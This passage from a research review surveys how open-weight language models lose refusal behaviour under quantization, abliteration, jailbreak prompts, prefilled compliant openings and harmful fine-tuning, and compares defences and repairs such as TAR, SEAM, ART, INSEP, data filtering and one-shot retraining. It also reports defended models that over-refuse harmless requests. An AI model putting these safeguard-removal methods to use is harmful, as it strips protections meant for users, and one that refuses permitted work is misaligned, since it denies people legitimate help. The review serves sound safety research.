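*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a safety fine-tune. Its six models include Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of the reasoning model Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, and an abliterated copy of Qwen3-4B. In all six, quantizing to 4 bits either lowered the share of harmful responses to StrongREJECT requests, by up to 2.9 percentage points, or left it unchanged. The share fell from 34.5 to 32.9 per cent for SafeRL and from 90.4 to 87.5 per cent for the abliterated copy,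 so quantization did not undo the abliteration either.

SafeRL's high starting figure is probably due to the grader. SafeRL's developers trained it to offer safe alternatives instead of flatly refusing, and the StrongREJECT grader often scored these longer answers as harmful. Comparing the scores before and after quantization is more useful because the same grader produced both. However, Prosvirnin and colleagues turned reasoning off, so the result doesn't show how quantization affects reasoning traces.

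Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, did test models while they were reasoning. (This is a third group with a first author named Yang.) They quantized two distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, to 4 bits and tried two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts, H-CoT and Mousetrap. GPT-4o rated how harmful each response was on a six-point scale, where higher is worse. Each cell gives results for the original model, then the GPTQ version, then the AWQ version.

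| Model | H-CoT | Mousetrap | AIME mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1-8B | 2.92, 3.54, 2.68 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 46.7, 26.7, 46.7 |
| Distilled R1-32B | 3.18, 3.10, 3.10 | 1.50, 0.64, 1.40 | 75.0, 50.0, 43.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.46, 3.60, 3.36 | 1.24, 1.72, 1.26 | 66.7, 63.3, 63.3 |

The ratings moved in both directions. Yang and colleagues argue that the apparent improvements came mostly from failed attempts, in which the model tried to help but produced nothing usable, since refusals rarely became more common. That explanation fits the results on Mousetrap, whose prompts take a lot of reasoning to decode, but not those of the 8-billion-weight model under GPTQ, which became more harmful on H-CoT despite losing 20 points in mathematics. None of the three models had a published safety fine-tune. Both prompt sets consist of jailbreaks, so plainly worded requests remain untested.

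Small errors could in principle build up over a long trace, because each slightly altered word influences the next. Yang and colleagues found that activations drifted further from the original in deeper layers, but they measured this at a single token, not along the trace. Their breakdown of failed attempts is weak evidence against slow accumulation, since about 70 per cent of the failures after quantization or pruning (deleting some weights) arose in the planning and first steps of reasoning.

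In the 8-billion-weight distilled R1 model, the opening of the trace can determine whether the model refuses, so an early error caused by quantization could be enough to change the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that refusal develops more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, so quantization may affect the two models differently. Nobody appears to have compared their traces before and after quantization.

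Long traces also give people a reason to compress the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the share of HarmBench refusals that turned into compliance when only the cache was quantized. Across six models, this share was 1 to 10 per cent at 8 bits, 0.4 to 20 per cent at 4 bits and 50 to 96 per cent at 2 bits. Some of the losses at 4 bits followed the same pattern as copy B. For example, Mixtral lost 15.8 per cent of its original refusals, but its overall refusal rate rose slightly.

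### Repairing a quantized model, or protecting it beforehand

Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' method, repairs a model after quantization. The original and quantized models both respond to a set of prompts, and training teaches the quantized model to prefer the original's response, y₁, to its own, y₂. It lowers the loss

−log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the quantized model as it started, and β controls how strongly the two responses pull apart. Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem most important for safety, which it finds by multiplying each weight by the gradient of a loss. In the main experiments these were the top 60 per cent, so the selection isn't very narrow.

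| Repair of a 4-bit Llama-2 chat model | Harmful compliance (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, no repair | 42.3 | – |
| QLoRA, same training on all weights | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| QLoRA, Q-resafe | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| LLM-QAT, no repair | 16.9 | – |
| LLM-QAT, same training on all weights | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| LLM-QAT, Q-resafe | 1.6 | 1.2 |

QLoRA and LLM-QAT are among the quantization methods that include training. Q-resafe's preference training restored the refusals, and choosing which weights to update mainly saved time. Updating only the top 20 per cent of weights took half an hour but left harmful compliance at 13.9 per cent. General conversation scores did not fall. At 2 bits, Q-resafe still left harmful compliance at 12.4 per cent, so it can't fully make up for very coarse rounding.

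Wee and colleagues instead protect safety during quantization. Their contrastive alignment loss is

L = KL(p_F ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_P ‖ p_Q),

where p_Q, p_F and p_P are the next-word probabilities of the quantized model, the safety-trained original and the pretrained model from which the original was made. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the safe original, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained model. Each term covers only 500 words of the vocabulary. For the second, these are the words on which the two reference models disagree most. The method adjusts how the weights are scaled and rotated before rounding, and needs only 128 samples of ordinary text.

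The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, with both weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. OSTQuant is the method that Wee and colleagues built on.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Quantizing Llama-2-7B took about 26 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 22, and the finished model runs no slower. Only the Llama-3.1 gain is large enough to be meaningful, because changing α shifted that model's score by a point or two with no clear pattern. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe option, not whether it refuses a harmful request.

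Both repairs come from experiments on chat models. For a model like STAR-1, the natural model to push away from would be the distilled R1 model before safety fine-tuning. Anyone can download that model, but nobody seems to have tried using it this way.

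## Can safety be trained so that it survives?

No known method reliably keeps an open-weight model refusing when someone with its weights tries to remove its refusals. Several methods make removal harder, but they mostly protect against the kinds of tampering their developers anticipated, and outside tests tend to find less protection than the developers reported. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has held up much better, but it works only for subjects a developer can identify in advance, and the model can still use information that someone supplies. Nearly all of this evidence comes from chat models and pretrained models. A few experiments include Qwen3 reasoning models, but they don't assess whether the reasoning traces are safe.

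### Preparing a model for harmful fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training makes the current model refuse. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, tries to make the model refuse even after an attack. As *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) explains, it does this by simulating tampering during training. At each step, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. If A(θ) stands for the weights θ after a simulated attack A, training lowers

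E[H(A(θ))] + λR(θ),

where H is high when the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, E averages over the simulated attacks, and R penalises any loss of ordinary ability. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a whole attack is often infeasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

SEAM, a later method, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A small harmful training step of size η changes the harmless loss by about −η(g₁ · g₂). SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. This makes g₁ · g₂ negative, so each step towards harmful answers raises the harmless loss and makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker should end up with a model that answers harmful requests but has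 lost too much ability to be useful.

Circuit breakers disrupt the internal representations that a model needs to produce harmful text. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the training aims to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and to move activations on harmful text to a right angle to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations.

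### Developers' claims and outside tests

Developers often report that a defended model withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that in outside tests the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. Casper and colleagues add that methods that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

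TamperBench, the benchmark that searches for the most harmful version of each model, gives similar results. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended copies of the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 chat model, all released by the defences' developers. The defences included TAR, circuit breakers, LAT and a variant of circuit breakers called CRL. After harmless training, the CRL model's average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but after harmful training both scored 0.85.

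TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Part of TAR's apparent protection may therefore come from a less capable model writing worse answers.

The group itself also applied seven defences to three models, including the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on Qwen3-8B and the Llama chat model. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and the models still became harmful. TAR lowered the Llama chat model's average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

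Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only a small share of the examples was harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect a developer whose training data include a few harmful examples by mistake. After full-strength harmful training, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every tuned version of Booster and TAR.

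A defence against fine-tuning may also do little against other modifications. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, abliterated an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model with and without the defences SEAM and TAR. The table gives harmful compliance rates (%) on three sets of requests before and after abliteration and, in the last column, the MMLU score before abliteration.

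| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 | 47.4 |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but it lowered the MMLU score by 20 points. Its results are also uncertain, because the paper gives its harmful compliance rate on HarmBench as 33 per cent in this comparison and 77 per cent elsewhere, for what appears to be the same test.

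The table also overstates how often a single edited model would comply, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited copies answered it. When they chose one copy in advance, compliance on BeaverTails was 58 per cent for SEAM and 6 per cent for TAR.

### Defences against abliteration

Several groups have tried to protect refusal directly against abliteration. ReFAT, from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), trains a model to give safe answers while its refusal direction is removed from the activations. The training program recalculates the direction regularly as the weights change. The direction stays in place during ordinary use.

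Kuo and colleagues propose a similar defence called ART, or abliteration-resistant tuning. Each training step abliterates a temporary copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that an abliterated copy would be less likely to give harmful answers. They say ART reduces the success of three attacks by 10 to 20 per cent: abliteration, supplying a compliant start to the answer, and the two combined. Some individual reductions were larger. In a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, harmful compliance after abliteration fell from 93 to 49 per cent with ART alone, from 80 to 64 per cent when they added ART to SEAM, and from 76 to 55 per cent when they added it to TAR. ART alone also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11 per cent.

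Their results for the larger Llama model show why one defence isn't enough:

| Defence | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning (%) | Harmful compliance after abliteration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART did not protect against fine-tuning, and even the combination left the model complying with 43 to 67 per cent of harmful requests. After abliteration, the model trained with TAR complied with 83 per cent of BeaverTails requests in this experiment, compared with 26 per cent in the earlier one. The undefended model's rate was also higher, at 99 per cent compared with 85, so this test was probably harder, but that explains only part of the difference.

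Another approach changes the refusals themselves. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small chat models to give a full explanation whenever they refuse. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in the original models. The idea resembles natural safety targets, though that method was meant to survive harmless fine-tuning. Explaining the harm in a reasoning trace before refusing does not always give the same protection. GPT-OSS-20B reasons about safety policies in its trace, yet abliteration removed nearly all its refusals.

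The widest comparison of these defences comes from a group at JPMorgan Chase. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained six published defences and their own on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Their method, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. For each request, let p be the amount of its activation that lies along that direction. INSEP lowers the separability

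d = (average p for harmful − average p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless).

If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, d falls to 0.08. The denominator prevents the model from lowering d just by shrinking all its activations. INSEP also trains the model to repeat its original refusals and helpful answers, so that it keeps refusing by some means that removing the direction doesn't affect.

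The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with harm measured from 0 to 1. The search column gives harm after an automated search for an effective edit, and the next column gives the share of responses that answered the question asked.

| Defence | Harm, standard edit | Harm, search | Direct answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 98.7 | 78.2 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99.5 | 78.3 |
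| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 96.6 | 77.7 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 | 98.4 | 73.5 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 98.8 | 78.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 52.7 | 66.3 |

ReFAT was designed for this kind of attack but barely helped. ART worked well against the standard edit and much less well against the search. AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal by editing the weights, seems the safest, but it often produced text that didn't answer the question. Truong (2026), who developed AMRA, had reported modest gains in refusal after abliteration in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, of 2.16 points on a Llama model and 14.70 points on a Gemma model. Low harm is often a sign of damage in the other models too. LAT reduced the smallest Llama model's harm to 0.003, but the model refused 86 per cent of harmless test prompts.

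INSEP's results look strong, but they come from its developers. The prompts used to find the refusal direction largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, although Brugere and colleagues report that the defence also held when the two sets were separate. They ran the other defences with their published settings. Tuning most of these defences improved them, but on Qwen2.5-7B the best still scored 0.763, compared with INSEP's 0.864, on the group's combined measure of safety and usefulness. More importantly, they didn't test harmful fine-tuning or an attacker who adapts the search for a direction to the defended model. They also released no defended weights, so checking the result requires repeating the training.

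### Resisting small random changes

Quantization and hardware faults disturb a model without anyone aiming at its safety. *Aligned but Fragile* adds a short stage of zeroth-order optimisation after ordinary safety training to protect against such disturbances. Ordinary training calculates the slope of the loss at the current weights. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates it from the loss f at two nearby settings:

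[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β · v,

where v is a random direction and β sets how far to look. Because the estimate depends on the neighbouring weights, training favours regions where slightly altered copies of the model are also safe.

The table gives harmful compliance on HarmBench for a Llama-3 chat model with 8 billion weights, in per cent.

| Disturbance | As released | After ordinary safety training | After the zeroth-order stage |
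|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Random noise in the activations | 25.7 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The new stage improved results by at most 2.4 points here, though with a different judge, the gain for 4-bit weights and activations was 7.3 points. The researchers checked whether the gain was simply due to longer training and found that ten additional ordinary steps helped less than ten zeroth-order ones. The stage adds about 13 per cent to the training time.

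The researchers got similar results with Qwen2-7B, another chat model. They didn't test fine-tuning or abliteration, and there is little reason to expect the method to stop either. An attacker chooses changes specifically to weaken refusal, and a random change rarely points in the direction that would weaken it most.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All the methods so far try to control what a model does with its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep a model from learning certain things. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biological topics that could help someone develop a weapon. A quick keyword check cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents. In one version of the filter, a trained classifier then judged some of the rest, while a stricter version dropped every flagged document. Filtering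 used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The group tested the models with biology questions that are harmless themselves but related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard test's four-option questions, so the group removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on that version, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

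Teaching the filtered models the missing knowledge was also difficult. They still had much less of it than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Harmless training on encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

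O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably do more. They suspect that good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the harmless research dataset and tests they used cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Restoring missing knowledge requires text that contains it, whereas a few examples of compliance are enough to remove refusals.

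Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. The group wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular scientific paper. When the summary was in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

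This weakness matters less if the attacker could read the same text without the model. But a model might also find, select and combine sources for a user. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, so a model's ignorance may still hinder it even when it has a search tool. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This removed the unwanted ability with less harm to other abilities than document filtering, and it worked better on larger models. According to the paper, the trend may not continue, since a sufficiently capable model could learn the ability from the few dangerous passages a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt.

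### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusal

A safety-trained model can usually still produce the answers it refuses to give. Fine-tuning only has to stop it refusing, and training it to comply with requests in general works for every subject. A model trained on filtered data may not refuse, but the attacker has to teach it the missing facts.

Dombrowski and colleagues measure dangerous capability as accuracy multiplied by compliance. In the earlier invented example, fine-tuning raised the large model's score from 0.04 to 0.72. If filtering had first cut that model's accuracy from 80 to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, the same fine-tuning would raise the score only to about 0.23, and the model's correct answers would be lucky guesses.

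Filtering is less reliable for general behaviour than for technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, and whose models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one project's models themselves, filtering didn't consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to write an insult or attempt a harmful request, so it can learn these behaviours from almost any text. Technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a filter can find.

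Filtering is therefore best suited to dangers that depend on an identifiable body of technical knowledge. For others, such as stalking, fraud or abuse, developers have to teach the model to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for entire fields of science or engineering but less well for niche topics. They also doubt that it can separate offensive hacking from cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

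### Teaching safety during pretraining

Developers can also teach refusal and caution during pretraining. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this makes refusal harder to remove. They used six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights, each pretrained on data that handled harmful material differently. Some versions used only text rated safe. Others added unsafe text rewritten as educational material, labels marking harmful content, or examples of refusal. The study also included four ordinary open models and an edited copy of all ten models, for a total of 20 systems. Each received 100 prompts, half of them harmful.

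The version with all the ingredients lost the fewest refusals after the edit. The version with safe and rewritten text initially refused more harmful prompts than any other, but stopped refusing many of them after the edit. Using only safe text didn't protect refusal either. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several signals spreads safety more widely through the model, which makes it harder to remove by editing one direction.

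The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because the group didn't measure how widely safety was spread. With 50 harmful prompts, sampling error can be as much as 14 percentage points either way, and the study reports no error bars. It also tested only one kind of edit. Qwen3-14B lost no refusals under that edit, but in Brugere and colleagues' tests the undefended Qwen3-14B had a lower combined score than every other undefended model except Mistral, so it probably resists some edits but not others.

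Developers are starting to combine filtering with later safety training, but not always in the way that O'Brien and colleagues' results support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the developers trained a separate model for safety and merged its behaviour into the final model. Their pretraining filters removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and they plan to add filters for individual harms later.

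### Reasoning models and the cost in ability

The best evidence on how these defences affect a reasoning model comes from tests on Qwen3-14B. On Brugere and colleagues' combined measure, where 1 is best, the model scored 0.34 with no added defence and 0.83 with INSEP. It scored about 0.57 with AMRA, about 0.56 with LAT, only 0.37 with ART, and 0.33 with circuit breakers, which was slightly worse than no defence. These results and the failures on Qwen3-8B in TamperBench suggest that methods developed for chat models don't automatically work on reasoning models.

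The harm to reasoning is less certain because most of these studies measure ability with multiple-choice tests of knowledge, which can miss damage to long reasoning. That damage can be large. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, safety training with immediate refusals lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by 31 points. INSEP might do less harm because it trains a model on its own earlier responses, as ThinkSafe does, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on difficult mathematics or on the safety of reasoning traces.

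Filtering is even less well tested on reasoning models. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training and couldn't hold a conversation or write a useful reasoning trace. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so its success may depend on how a developer does it. A strong reasoning model might also infer some of the missing facts from those it learned. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't make an existing model, such as a distilled R1, safer.

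## How cheaply can lost safety be restored?

Developers can often restore a model's refusals of harmful requests in minutes, sometimes with a single training example. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, though three of the studies below include reasoning models. All the studies test whether refusals return, but few test whether the repaired model still answers harmless requests that look dangerous, and only one examines its reasoning traces closely.

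### Keeping safety during later training

Safety is easiest to protect during the new training. Yong and Bach found that s1.1-7B, a Qwen chat model trained on 1,000 reasoning problems, answered most harmful requests. They repeated the training from the original Qwen model, adding to the 1,000 problems 50 examples from STAR-1, a dataset whose reasoning traces are based on written safety policies. They did the same with a Llama model. The table gives harmful compliance rates as percentages.

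| Test | Qwen, reasoning data only | Qwen, with 50 safety examples | Llama, reasoning data only | Llama, with 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| StrongREJECT, compliant start supplied | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The Qwen model's scores on MATH-500 and GPQA did not fall. Many of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, so the examples mostly taught the model to refuse even when its reasoning included justifications for complying.

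Adding more of the same data would probably help little. On the Llama model, training on the full STAR-1 dataset gave 7.8 per cent on StrongREJECT and 21.4 per cent on WildJailbreak, barely better than training on 50 examples. Yong and Bach suggest that resisting jailbreaks requires training on jailbreak prompts, which their 50 examples did not include.

This remedy prevents damage rather than repairing it, so someone who has only the finished, unsafe model would also need the starting model and the reasoning data to apply it. Yong and Bach also did not measure over-refusal, which matters because STAR-1 contains no harmless prompts and has caused a lot of over-refusal when used alone.

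*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The researchers borrowed six methods from continual learning, the field that tries to prevent this. They gave a pretrained Llama-2 model safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless, and then trained it on one of three tasks. The last three columns give harmful compliance in per cent.

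| Method | What the developer must keep | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | Safety examples and the safe model's outputs for them | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refresh learning | Safety examples and a measure of each weight's importance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | Safety examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
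| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | Safe model's weights | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MagMax | Pretrained and safe models' weights | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Safe model's weights and a measure of their importance | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

The three methods that keep safety examples did best. DER replays them during the new training and lowers

L = L₀ + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where L₀ is the loss on the new task, f(x) is the model's scores for every possible next token on a stored example x, and z is the scores the safe model gave. These scores hold more information than a written refusal, because they also record how strongly the safe model favoured the words it did not choose. LwF instead keeps the model's internal representations of the new task's data close to the safe model's. It needs no safety examples, but the safe model has to process the new data too.

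DER lowered accuracy on the new tasks by 1.0 to 2.8 points. When 10 per cent of the mathematics data consisted of harmful examples, harmful compliance was 2.3 per cent with DER and 76.7 per cent with ordinary training. Simply mixing safety examples into the data gave 5.8 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from having the examples at all. When DER stored 50 examples instead of 250, harmful compliance rose only to 3.5 per cent, which is consistent with Yong and Bach's result, also with 50 examples.

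LwF failed when 20 per cent of the data were harmful, with compliance rising to 55.6 per cent. (On each of the three tasks, its reported rate is the same with no harmful data as with 10 per cent, which may be a copying error.) With 10 per cent harmful data, its one advantage over DER was that it refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, 1 to 3 per cent compared with 9 to 16 per cent. Alssum and colleagues don't give the refusal rate before task training, so some of DER's over-refusal may come from the models' original safety training.

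### One example after the damage

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired chat models that had stopped refusing harmful requests by training each one for ten passes over one harmful question and a short refusal. (This group is separate from those behind RealSafe-R1, DataRx and natural safety targets.) The table gives harmful compliance before and after the repair, in per cent.

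| Earlier training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 17.0 | 100.0 → 10.6 |
| Database queries | 18.5 → 0.0 | 34.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 9.7 |
| School mathematics | 7.6 → 0.0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 14.5 → 9.1 |
| Summarising chats | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |

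Every repaired model complied with harmful requests less often than the original, and the amount of earlier harmful training made almost no difference. Accuracy on the three harmless tasks changed by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked when the harmful training data included the repair question paired with a harmful answer. On a Llama-2 chat model, the repair took 0.02 GPU hours, a little over a minute, while a rival method that also reduced compliance to zero took 2.45 GPU hours.

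Zhang and colleagues chose the example from 256 candidates by searching for the one that brought the damaged model's responses to harmful requests closest to the original model's while changing its responses on the new task least. This search needs the original weights, but other developers can probably skip it, because examples from three public datasets worked about as well as the selected one, a question about how to bypass security checks. It seems important that the question be general. In a damaged Llama-2 model, three general examples left harmful compliance at 0.3 per cent or less, while an example about malware left it at 16.4 per cent.

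Zhang and colleagues did not run an over-refusal benchmark. They tested general knowledge and conversation, where scores barely moved, so the repaired models had not begun refusing everything. But these tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model that had become too cautious about such questions could still score well on them. Over-refusal is worth checking for because all three models ended up refusing more than they originally did. It also appeared in a related experiment. When the group applied the safety correction directly to the weights at more than 1.2 times its normal strength, the model began refusing harmless requests and its task performance fell rapidly.

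### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that nearly all refusals push a model's weights in the same few directions. The gradient g of one weight matrix can be split into simple patterns of change,

g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where uᵢ and vᵢ describe a pattern and σᵢ is its strength, with the strongest first. The share of the gradient in the first k patterns is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

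If a gradient had three patterns with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the first would hold 9/11 of it, or 82 per cent. The gradients in the four open models that the group examined were low-rank, meaning that a few patterns held most of the gradient. The first 20 patterns, out of thousands of possible ones, held 86 to 95 per cent.

The group then compared the directions from a single general example with those from all 256 candidates. They overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. If the directions are this similar, one example can stand in for many. Adding only the 20 strongest patterns to the weights of damaged models also restored their refusals without further training.

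The low rank alone is weak evidence. Each token adds at most one to the rank of a weight matrix's gradient, so any short example produces a low-rank gradient, whether or not it concerns safety. The overlap between examples is more informative, but the group reports no comparable figure for harmless text, so some of the overlap may come from features that all short replies share.

The group also proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps depends on the rank, not the number of weights. Consistent with this, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. However, the proof concerns how quickly the model learns the repair example, and doesn't explain why learning to refuse one question makes a model refuse hundreds of others.

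Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler reason, because their damaged chat models mostly refused again when made to begin with an apology. The repair example also begins with an apology, and training on it may do little more than make that opening likely again. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains the opening's importance by arguing that training signals weaken later in a response, so safety training mainly changes the first few words. In a Llama chat model, the KL divergence from the pretrained model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on.

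If this is right, one example should restore safety only in models that still have an underlying tendency to refuse. It might do little for the smallest distilled R1 models, which had little safety behaviour to begin with.

### Reusing neurons or adapters from a safe model

Two other repairs take something from a safe model and reuse it in versions that developers have trained for new purposes. Behrouzi and colleagues reuse the locations of neurons. Their method, neuron-selective tuning (NeST), finds neurons in the original model that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, and groups those that respond alike. Every neuron i in group c then receives the same correction,

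Wᵢ′ = Wᵢ + U_c,

where Wᵢ is the neuron's existing weights and U_c is the only part that training changes. A fine-tuned version keeps the original's layout, so the list of neurons still applies.

Across ten fine-tuned models, this reduced average harmful compliance with jailbreak prompts from 53.8 to 0.8 per cent, and to no more than 1.6 per cent in any model. Among the models specialised for reasoning, compliance fell from 72.2 to 0.2 per cent in a financial model and from 61.1 to 1.1 per cent in a mathematics model. This is the best evidence here that a finished reasoning model can be made to refuse harmful requests again.

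The repair updates about 0.4 million weights on average, thousands of times fewer than the whole model contains, but it uses about 20,000 examples, half of them harmless. When Behrouzi and colleagues trained the original models on the same data, updating all the weights worked equally well (1.0 per cent harmful compliance, against 1.1), so updating only selected neurons mainly saves memory and storage.

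The repair's side effects are also uncertain. In the original models, average scores fell by 0.9 points on school mathematics, 4.9 on science questions and 3.7 on general knowledge. The paper gives no scores for the skills that the ten specialised models had learned. The original models wrongly refused only 0.9 per cent of harmless questions, but these were ordinary questions from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle questions that merely sound dangerous. The safety test also never counted a response as harmful if it contained an explicit refusal, so it could have missed harmful details elsewhere in the response.

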